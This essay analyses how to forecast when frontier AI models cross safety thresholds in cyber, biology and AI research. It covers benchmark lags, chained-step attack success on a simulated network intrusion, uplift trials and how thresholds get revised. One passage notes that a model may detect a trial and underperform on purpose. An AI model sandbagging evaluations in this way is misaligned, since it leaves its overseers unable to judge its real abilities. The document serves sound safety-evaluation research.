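Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cyber, probably by two or three months, though some of that extra lag may not be specific to cyber. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A cyber test that few developers have trained for might show a longer lag for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, a task unrelated to security.

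Developers can change how far a specific capability deviates from what a general index predicts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. In August, Z.ai instead saw an increase it had not expected. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (2026) quotes the company as saying that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it expanded the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Since even a developer can fail to predict such a change, an outside forecaster should not assume that last year's deviation will hold for the next release.

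### When every step has to succeed

Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. If a task has *n* steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ.

If a model completes each step of a task with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing all 32 steps is 19% when *p* is 95%, 38% when it is 97% and 72.5% when it is 99%. A rise in *p* from 95% to 99% therefore takes the model from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it, although a test of single steps would show only a four-point gain near the top of its scale.

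The next table shows how this affects a forecast. It uses an invented link curve for a single step, with a slope of 0.2 and a 50% success rate at an index value of 150.

| Index value | Success on one step | Success on all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 160 | 88% | 2% |
| 165 | 95% | 21% |
| 170 | 98% | 56% |
| 175 | 99% | 81% |

The whole task reaches 50% success at an index of about 169, 19 points later than a single step. At 14 points a year, that is a delay of about 16 months. Success on the whole task rises only somewhat more steeply, going from 20% to 80% over 10 index points instead of 14. A long chain mainly delays success and makes it hard to see coming. At 160, single-step scores are approaching their ceiling while whole-task scores are still close to zero, so neither test gives much warning.

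Real steps are not all equally difficult. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore give each stage of an attack its own probability. When an attack needs every stage, the probabilities multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

When any one of several routes is enough, as with two different ways of getting started, the attempt fails only if every route fails. For two routes,

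P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A model will cross a capability threshold earlier if it can complete the task by more than one route. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance of success. On the invented link curve, one route reaches a 50% chance at an index value of 150, but three equally difficult routes together reach it at about 143. Repeated attempts have the same effect. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. A forecaster who treats a task as one fixed chain, when an attacker could switch routes or try again, will predict too late a date for the crossing.

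### What independence leaves out

The multiplication formula is exact if each probability is the chance of completing a stage given that the model has completed all the earlier ones. It can be wrong if a forecaster measures each step separately, or takes an average, and multiplies the results. Suppose a model completes every step in half of its runs, but has only a 90% chance of completing each step in the other half because it has misread the situation. Its average success rate per step is 95%, which suggests a 19% chance of completing 32 steps. The actual chance is 52%, because the first half of the runs always succeed and about 3% of the others do.

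When alternative routes tend to fail together, the overall chance of success falls instead. If two routes with a 30% chance each always fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 30% instead of rising to 51%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out correlation between stages and doesn't adjust the probabilities for the attacker's skill.

AISI's range called The Last Ones shows how much this matters. It simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anterola and colleagues collected these results:

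| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a smaller budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

If the steps were equally hard and independent, and each run ended at the first failure, an average of 22 steps would mean a 97.6% success rate per step and a 46% chance of finishing. GPT-5.5 finished a much smaller share of its runs than that, and Mythos Preview a somewhat larger share. GPT-5.5's average is consistent with a fifth of its runs finishing and the rest stopping at around step 19 or 20. With six runs completed, Mythos Preview would have the same average only if the other four stopped at around step 7.

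Some of the difference may not be real. With ten runs each, two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in six. For a result of 2 in 10, Anterola and colleagues estimate a true completion rate between 3% and 56%. AISI itself reports 3 completions for GPT-5.5. The Mythos Preview row may also combine two versions of the model, since AISI first reported 3 completions in April and the 6 comes from a later version.

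GLM-5.2's results also suggest that the steps are unequal. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If one step blocks nearly every model, progress on the other 31 poorly predicts when a model will finish, and the first model to get past that step may finish surprisingly often.

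Performance also depends on the token budget. Anterola and colleagues report that raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The index value at which models start to finish the range therefore depends on how much computing an attacker can afford.

### The debate on sudden abilities

The same arithmetic was central to an earlier debate about whether abilities appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous capabilities behaved like this, benchmark trends would give no warning that a model was about to cross a threshold.

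Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the jumps came from the scoring. For example, a model may get credit for a multiplication problem only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit is p, its chance of getting all n digits right is roughly pⁿ, so its score stays near zero and then climbs even if p improves smoothly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

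This explains many jumps well, but it is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because a capability threshold usually concerns the whole task. A model that completes 31 of 32 steps has not completed the attack. Partial credit shows progress toward completion but does not make the final outcome any less abrupt. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16 between November 2025 and February 2026, while full completions stayed at zero. Full completions alone would have given no warning of the jump in April, but the step counts showed that models were already halfway through the task.

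*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines multiple-choice tests, where a model picks the option to which it gives the highest probability. A model that gives the right answer 40% will answer correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability the right answer will get as models grow, and also how the rest will be divided among the wrong answers. Across five families of models and twelve benchmarks, each stage of turning probabilities into a final score weakened the relationship with scale.

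Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more success in the same year by predicting from other benchmarks instead of from scale alone. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they looked for a few common factors behind many models' scores. The first factor is the weighted combination of benchmarks that explains the most variation between models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite a figure of around 80% for it in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Ruan and colleagues used the top three factors and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could estimate from weaker models.

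Pimpale and colleagues then tested how well the first factor alone predicts a benchmark left out of its calculation. They used 38 models and six benchmarks, and always predicted newer models' scores from older models. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for predictions from training compute and 14.6 for predictions from release date. Near the middle of a link curve, an error of 6.8 percentage points corresponds to about 1.3 index points if the curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's and 3.4 if it is as shallow as WeirdML's. This result is encouraging for ordinary benchmarks, although the average probably includes some easy predictions near the ends of the curve.

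Large jumps still happen. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. The ECI rises about 7 points in that time. A steep curve is expected here because winning a game requires many good decisions in a row. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend on an index that already allows for S-shaped curves, so scoring can't explain every surprise. Some abilities have also lagged despite years of gains on the general index. *The Epoch Brief* of 8 July reported that a benchmark Epoch AI built on the board game Earthborne Rangers showed little evidence that models learn from repeated attempts.

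### Hazard tests and general capability

Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge tend to follow the general trend. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of safety benchmarks with a general capability score built from ordinary ones. One of the safety benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. More capable models knew considerably more of this material, so a developer that improves its models in general should expect them to become more hazardous even without special training. Practical cyber skills have since risen with general ability, although the scaling of the Cyber ECI may exaggerate how closely the two match.

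Even a strong correlation can be too weak for a threshold forecast. Suppose the index and a specific capability have a correlation of *r*, and models have a standard deviation of *S* points on both. The typical local deviation is then

S√(1 − r²).

Across several years of models, the standard deviation of scores on the specific capability, *S*, might be 15 points. A correlation of 0.9 with the general index would then leave a typical prediction error, σ, of 6.5 points. Reducing σ to 3 points would take a correlation of 0.98. If a model's predicted score is 3 points below a threshold, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is 16% when σ is 3 and 32% when σ is 6.5.

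A measured deviation would be most useful in biology, where the public evidence is thinnest. Epoch AI's field indices cover mathematics, software engineering and cyber, but not biology. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology and found too little evidence to support one. Multiple-choice questions about pathogens test knowledge, whereas laboratory work is another long series of steps, some of which a model can't perform for the user. A forecaster therefore has little choice but to set *d* to zero for biology and use a wide σ. Even in cyber, which researchers have measured far more thoroughly, GPT-5.5 was about 4 points away from what its general score implied.

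## Uncertainty about where a threshold lies

A developer writes a capability threshold in words, studies it through proxy tests, and then decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. The threshold is therefore not fixed the way the winning line in a two-party election is. Even a forecaster who knew a model's index value exactly would have to guess the threshold's location, τ. In biology, that guess is probably the larger source of error, and a better index can't correct it.

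### How the two errors combine

Let *e* be the standard error of a model's index value, and *u* the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about τ. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so

chance that the model has crossed = Φ((A − τ)/√(e² + u²)).

A local deviation would add a third squared term under the root. Suppose *e* is 2 points, which is about right for Claude Fable 5, and *u* is 6 points, which is an invented figure. The model is 4 points below the best estimate of τ.

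| Index error, *e* | Uncertainty in τ, *u* | Combined | Chance that the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6.3 | 26.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 6.1 | 25.5% |
| 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 25.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |

A perfect index would change the forecast by about one percentage point. Halving the uncertainty about τ would cut the estimated chance in half.

Anthropic's record on its threshold for helping novices gives a rough minimum for *u*. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and in April 2026 the company still found it hard to be confident about Claude Opus 4.7. At 14 points a year, the best ECI scores rose by about 13 points over those 11 months. If τ is equally likely to be anywhere in that 13-point range, its standard deviation is 13/√12, or about 4 points. The standard deviation is larger if τ could also lie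 outside the range.

The two errors are not always independent. An analyst might place τ at the index value of an earlier model that seemed to have just crossed the threshold. An error that inflates the values of both that model and the one being forecast then cancels out, and the forecast is more accurate than the formula suggests. But a misplaced τ shifts the forecast for every later model in the same direction, so testing more models against it doesn't average the error away.

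### What the biology tests measure

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that results on safe stand-in tasks don't always predict what people can do in practice. They suggest trusting a stand-in only after it has predicted results on similar tasks. That would help, but it would leave the last step, from a similar task to a real attack, unchecked. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of an attacker's chances can't be compared with outcomes.

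A developer can still set a passing mark on a proxy test, but the mark may be far from τ. Anthropic uses a test of virology knowledge and set its mark at 22.1%, the average score for experts. Anthropic reported 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the summary *RSP Evaluations* lists 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Leading models were already scoring more than double the mark when Opus 4.7 came out, in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was still unsure whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the novice threshold.

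In another set of tests, models complete long virology tasks without help. Anthropic treats a score below 0.5 as ruling out the novice-level ability and a score above 0.8 as evidence for it. On one of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Opus 4.5 scored 0.845, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. Opus 4.6 was the newest of the three and knew more biology overall, but it was the only one to score below 0.8. Anthropic sensibly described its score as being at the 0.8 mark anyway, which shows that people still interpret the number.

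By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests of expert-level help were "largely saturated" and could no longer rule out that ability. The company relied mainly on specialists who probed the model and on trials with human participants.

### The expert trials and the signal of 2

In the best-known of these trials, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had a Claude model, and the control group had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. Uplift is the average score of the group with the model divided by the control group's average. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results it would treat as an important signal: uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

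| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |

The uplift figures seem to approach 2 steadily, with Opus 4.5 just short. Its score and uplift imply that the control group averaged about 0.34, so the group with the model would have reached the signal if it had averaged 0.01 higher.

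Anthropic gave no sample sizes or confidence intervals with these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of such studies lists the sample size as "Not provided". Anthropic's other trials were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 in a trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon. A creative-biology trial for Opus 4.6 split 20 PhDs into two groups.

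As a rough calculation, if each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, each group's average would have a standard error of 0.15/√10, or about 0.047. This is 7% of the model group's score and 14% of the control group's. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 16% for the uplift, so an uplift of 1.97 would have a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.6. The difference between 1.82 and 1.97 would be well within sampling error, and the true uplift of Opus 4.5 could easily have been above 2 or below that of Opus 4.

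The trials differed in length as well as in the model used. Participants had four days with Opus 4.5 but two with Opus 4. Each control group had the same time as the group it was compared with, which makes the uplift figures fairer than the raw scores, but extra time may help one group more than the other. The fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 coincided with participants having one day less. In the creative-biology trial, Anthropic found no significant difference between the two models. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may detect that it is in a trial and underperform.

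In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.61 for Opus 4.5, down from the 0.668 it had published earlier, and 5.6 critical failures instead of 5.8. If the control group's score stayed the same, the uplift would fall from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below the figure for Opus 4.

Anthropic also changed the signal by lowering the critical-failure mark from 4.5 to 1.8 after consulting experts. It considered the new mark closer to the difficulties of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. *RSP Evaluations* gives Mythos Preview an average of 4.3 failures, which would have met the old mark but is far above the new one. A forecaster who had correctly predicted 4.3 would still have been wrong about the signal unless they had also predicted the change.

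The change itself seems reasonable. Anthropic had said from the start that it might revise the marks, and that they were very conservative because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It also warned that the ability to write a protocol might be weak evidence of the ability to carry one out. Reaching 2 would have been a reason to investigate further, but nobody had shown that it was the point at which experts become able to build weapons they otherwise could not.

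The marks in other trials are no easier to interpret. In the weapon-acquisition trial for Opus 4, which concerned novices, Anthropic set the mark at a fivefold uplift and measured 2.53. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecast of biological thresholds, repeats Epoch AI's objection that the control group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%. Either the scale went above 100% or no model could have reached the mark.

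Vaccaro and colleagues recommend preregistered trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so a statistically nonsignificant result alone should not count as reassurance. They also propose estimating a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers need fewer trials. The virology task has only three published uplift figures, far too few to estimate such a formula.

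### Acting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

Developers have to decide how to treat a model before the evidence is clear. Anthropic said it switched on protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High even though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also acted before it was sure with Astra.

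This is a good policy for safety, but it changes what a forecaster has to predict. Suppose a developer acts once it sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. With the example's combined uncertainty of 6.3 points, it acts when its best model scores 8.1 points below the best estimate of τ. At 14 points a year, that is seven months before the estimated crossing. If it waits for a 25% chance, it acts when the model scores 4.3 points below the estimate, less than four months before the crossing. Better evidence would also delay the decision. If *u* fell from 6 to 3, a developer using the 10% rule would act only four months before the estimated crossing.

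A forecaster therefore needs to know how much risk the developer will accept, and companies don't publish that in a usable form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. The researchers concluded that vague commitments make the companies' decisions hard to predict.

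Companies can also reach different decisions about similar models. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025. Three months later, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's biology threshold, although it scored about 3 points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI. The two thresholds are worded differently, and Gemini may have been weaker in biology than its ECI score suggests. Even so, a forecaster who had inferred τ from OpenAI's decision would have predicted Google's incorrectly.

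Precautionary decisions are also poor data for estimating τ. An analyst who places the novice threshold at Opus 4's index value is using the point at which Anthropic became worried. In the example with the 10% rule, this would place τ about 8 points too low.

Forecasting questions can become ambiguous for the same reason. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after the release of GPT-5, cites a forecast that gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce a model at AI Safety Level 3 before the end of 2025. Anthropic had already activated protections at that level for Opus 4 in May, as a precaution. The few people who took part in the forecast presumably thought that a precautionary decision might not count.

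A developer may add safeguards even when it concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Fable 5 the same day with almost all biology queries blocked. A forecast that Mythos 5 would not cross the threshold would have been correct but useless to a business that planned to use Fable 5 for biology.

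### Thresholds that change or disappear

A forecast that a company will declare a crossing also depends on whether the company keeps the threshold. If a forecaster estimates a 20% chance that the company will drop or replace the threshold first, and a 60% chance that it will declare a crossing if the threshold stays unchanged, the chance of a declaration under the current wording is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

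Developers have revised their capability thresholds several times. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its first framework in 2023 and removed it from the 2025 version. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. According to its change log, Anthropic decided in October 2024 that the capability level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and that reaching it would prompt further testing instead.

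Anthropic never set a definite threshold for its cyber category. Its 2025 policy listed advanced cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite removed the category. Two months later, Mythos Preview showed the largest recent jump in cyber ability. Someone who had correctly forecast that jump would still have been wrong to expect Anthropic to declare a cyber threshold crossed.

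Changing the wording of the novel-weapons threshold can affect whether a model is judged to have crossed it. In April 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its system card for Opus 4.7, that "many models already" gave such help under "a very literal reading" of those words. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text.

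Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May. The new version raises the ability required, since a model must now be able to stand in for scarce specialists. It also lowers the harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called the change a clarification. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but said that the model without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under a literal reading of the old text, Mythos 5 could well have crossed it.

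Anthropic had good reason to replace a definition that many existing models arguably met. It had said in advance that it would, and it keeps a public change log. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a definition or weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Either kind of change moves the threshold τ in a forecast, even if the models stay the same.

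### The case for judgement

In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. It argued that such tests can miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before a model is dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The company now has to make a case that its models are safe, using the best evidence available at the time.

The biology record supports much of this. If Anthropic had tied its decision to the virology knowledge test, models would have crossed the threshold long before there was any clear sign that they could replace an expert. If it had committed to the old critical-failure mark, Mythos Preview would have crossed it in a trial where, according to *RSP Evaluations*, no participant produced a complete protocol. A fixed threshold can also fail in the more dangerous direction, by missing a model that has learned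 to help in a way the test doesn't cover.

Relying on judgement also has drawbacks. Anthropic decided "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed that this was probably right but found that the conclusion rested on subjective evaluations. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of this part of its assessment. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated the model's ability, because human participants had roughly 2 to 10 times more resources.

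With so few experts, replacing two or three of them might change the verdict. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges the general problem that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### The case for auditable numbers

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that are the same for every company and that outsiders can check, though companies could set stricter ones. They argue that if each company writes and interprets its own thresholds, the most lenient company puts pressure on the others to follow.

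Their main example is from April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic did give only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which makes the example somewhat less damning. But it did so by choice, and nothing in its policy gave a forecaster reason to expect it.

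For cyber, they propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards if it completes this attack even once with a budget of 100 million tokens, with the test set-up and number of runs fixed in advance. They prefer this threshold to a success rate such as 5% because it is harder to dispute, and no model had completed the attack before 2026.

This rule would remove most of the uncertainty about wording, but it leaves a marginal zone because the number of runs partly determines the threshold. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single completion is enough to meet that requirement, however many runs there are. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. Zero completions in 10 runs would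 still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

The researchers also estimate the harm at stake by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each. They put the added harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year, but acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own assumptions. They scale the total to an estimate of global cybercrime damage whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they leave out AI's help to defenders. The proposed rule doesn't depend on the dollar figure, but the simulated attack is only a proxy for real crime, and a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more. No regulator yet has the power to enforce such a shared rule.

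They propose no working threshold for biology. A suitable test would have to cover the whole path to an attack, leave room for models to improve, and be trusted by more than one company. They found no test that met all three requirements. Uplift trials come closest to covering the whole path, but outsiders can't repeat them.

They offer a design for a future rule. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the hardest stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates into a range for the overall uplift. The rule would apply if the 90th percentile of that range was above a level fixed in advance, such as 2, so a developer would act if there was more than a 10% chance that the true uplift was above 2. This would put into writing the risk tolerance that companies now leave unstated, and a forecaster could use it directly.

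Such a rule would make a company's decisions easier to predict, but it would help less in forecasting the danger itself. If experts misjudge how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, every company will apply the same wrong number. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can validate the estimates against attacks that have never happened. Cyber incidents are common, though, so data on them should eventually reveal a badly placed threshold.

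## When the trend itself is the threshold: Anthropic's doubling test for AI research

Nearly every capability threshold concerns something that no index measures, so a forecaster has to guess the index value at which a model would cross it. Anthropic's AI-research threshold is a partial exception. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to start improving twice as fast as before, with AI itself plausibly responsible for much of the change. The slope of an index is direct evidence of the rate of improvement, and the threshold is already defined as a doubling of that rate. The forecaster therefore doesn't need a proxy test, but does need some confidence that the index reflects capabilities in general.

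In November 2026, Anthropic, METR and outside analysts looked at much the same trend and disagreed about whether it was above or below 2, even though the doubling test should be the easiest threshold in any safety framework to forecast.

### What has to double

Under Anthropic's policy, as Zinner describes it, a doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions. To meet the test, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power. The trend must also look likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

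The comparison with the fastest earlier progress matters because reasoning models had already doubled the pace by 2025, and AI automating research had little to do with it. Epoch AI found a one-off jump as well as a faster trend, but several curves fit each measure well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

Anthropic tracks its own progress with the AECI. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with relatively few scores linking these to Epoch AI's public data. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that the AECI leans heavily on autonomous coding tasks. If so, it may exaggerate general progress,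 though coding is closely related to AI research.

### Why a ratio of slopes is fragile

Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. To get a slope, the analyst divides that difference by the time between the models, *T* years, and so divides the error by *T* as well. If the baseline is exactly 15 points a year,

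error in the ratio = 2.8/(15T).

| Time between the two models | Error in the slope | Error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.3 points a year | 0.75 |
| 6 months | 5.7 points a year | 0.38 |
| 1 year | 2.8 points a year | 0.19 |
| 2 years | 1.4 points a year | 0.09 |

A 2-point error in a single score would shift the date when the index passes a fixed level by about seven weeks. With six months of data, errors of that size make it impossible to tell a ratio of 2 from one of 1.6. Scoring more models would reduce the error, but the baseline is also an estimate and adds its own error.

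An analyst can notice a change in pace fairly quickly. If the pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30, the extra progress exceeds two standard errors (5.7 points) after about four and a half months. But distinguishing a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1.8 by the same test would take almost two years, because they differ by only 3 points a year, and the pace would probably have changed again by then.

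A different problem is that a one-off jump can look like a doubling of the pace when the measurement window is short. Suppose models gain 15 points a year, except that one of them is 8 points better than expected. Over a six-month window containing that model, the gain is 7.5 + 8 = 15.5 points, or 31 a year, which is about twice the usual pace. Over a two-year window, the same jump raises the pace to only 19 points a year, or 1.27 times the usual pace.

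The slope also depends on whether models are dated from their release or from when the company's staff first had them. Suppose a company releases two models 180 days apart, but its staff had the earlier one for 60 days before release and the later one for only 30. The progress took 210 days, so using release dates would overstate the slope by 17%, enough to raise a ratio of 1.7 to about 2.

The ratio between two years' gains also depends on the relative size of the scale's upper and lower units. If the best models score 130, 145 and 175 in successive years, the pace has doubled from 15 points a year to 30. Compressing the scale above 145 by 10% would reduce the last gain from 30 points to 27 and the ratio from 2 to 1.8.

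### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for AI research that any outsider with an index could apply. The analyst chooses a measure of AI progress, estimates its baseline trend, and checks whether a new model breaks that trend. For Claude Mythos Preview, they used a baseline of 16.4 points a year and scores of 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, 152 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview.

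Mythos Preview came 134 days, or 0.367 years, after Opus 4.5. Its rate of progress from that model is therefore

(161 − 145)/0.367 = 43.6 points a year,

and dividing by 16.4 gives a ratio of 2.66. It came only 61 days, or 0.167 years, after Opus 4.6, so the rate from there is

(161 − 152)/0.167 = 53.9 points a year,

and the ratio is 3.29. Both ratios are above Anthropic's figure of 2 and below the limit of 5 that Anterola and colleagues suggest. Their limit matches one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold, under which a model brings a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

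The result depends heavily on small errors in the scores. If Mythos Preview's score were 2 points lower, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would be 2.6, and if it were 2 points higher, the ratio would be 4.0. Anthropic's own two-line fit, which bends at Opus 4.6, has a slope of 15.7 points a year before the bend and 67.4 after it, a ratio of about 4.3. That ratio is probably so much higher for the same two months because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's actual score.

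The choice of model matters even more. Claude Opus 4.7, also released that April, scored only one point higher on the public ECI than Opus 4.6, which came out 70 days earlier. That is about 5 points a year, well under half the usual rate. An analyst could have used one Anthropic release to argue that the rate of progress had tripled and another to argue that it had slowed.

A limit of 5 would keep most noise from triggering the rule, but it would also miss progress at three or four times the old rate. Anthropic's lower figure would catch that, though two months of fast progress are poor evidence of a doubling that is supposed to last a year.

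### What METR was allowed to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a longer record in November. The work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR had scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models. METR also knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so an analyst can avoid the problem with release dates.

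METR took no payment for this work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

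The redactions are the biggest limitation. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR says the redactions covered a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

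### An estimate of 1.9

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish only the part of its evidence that came from the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

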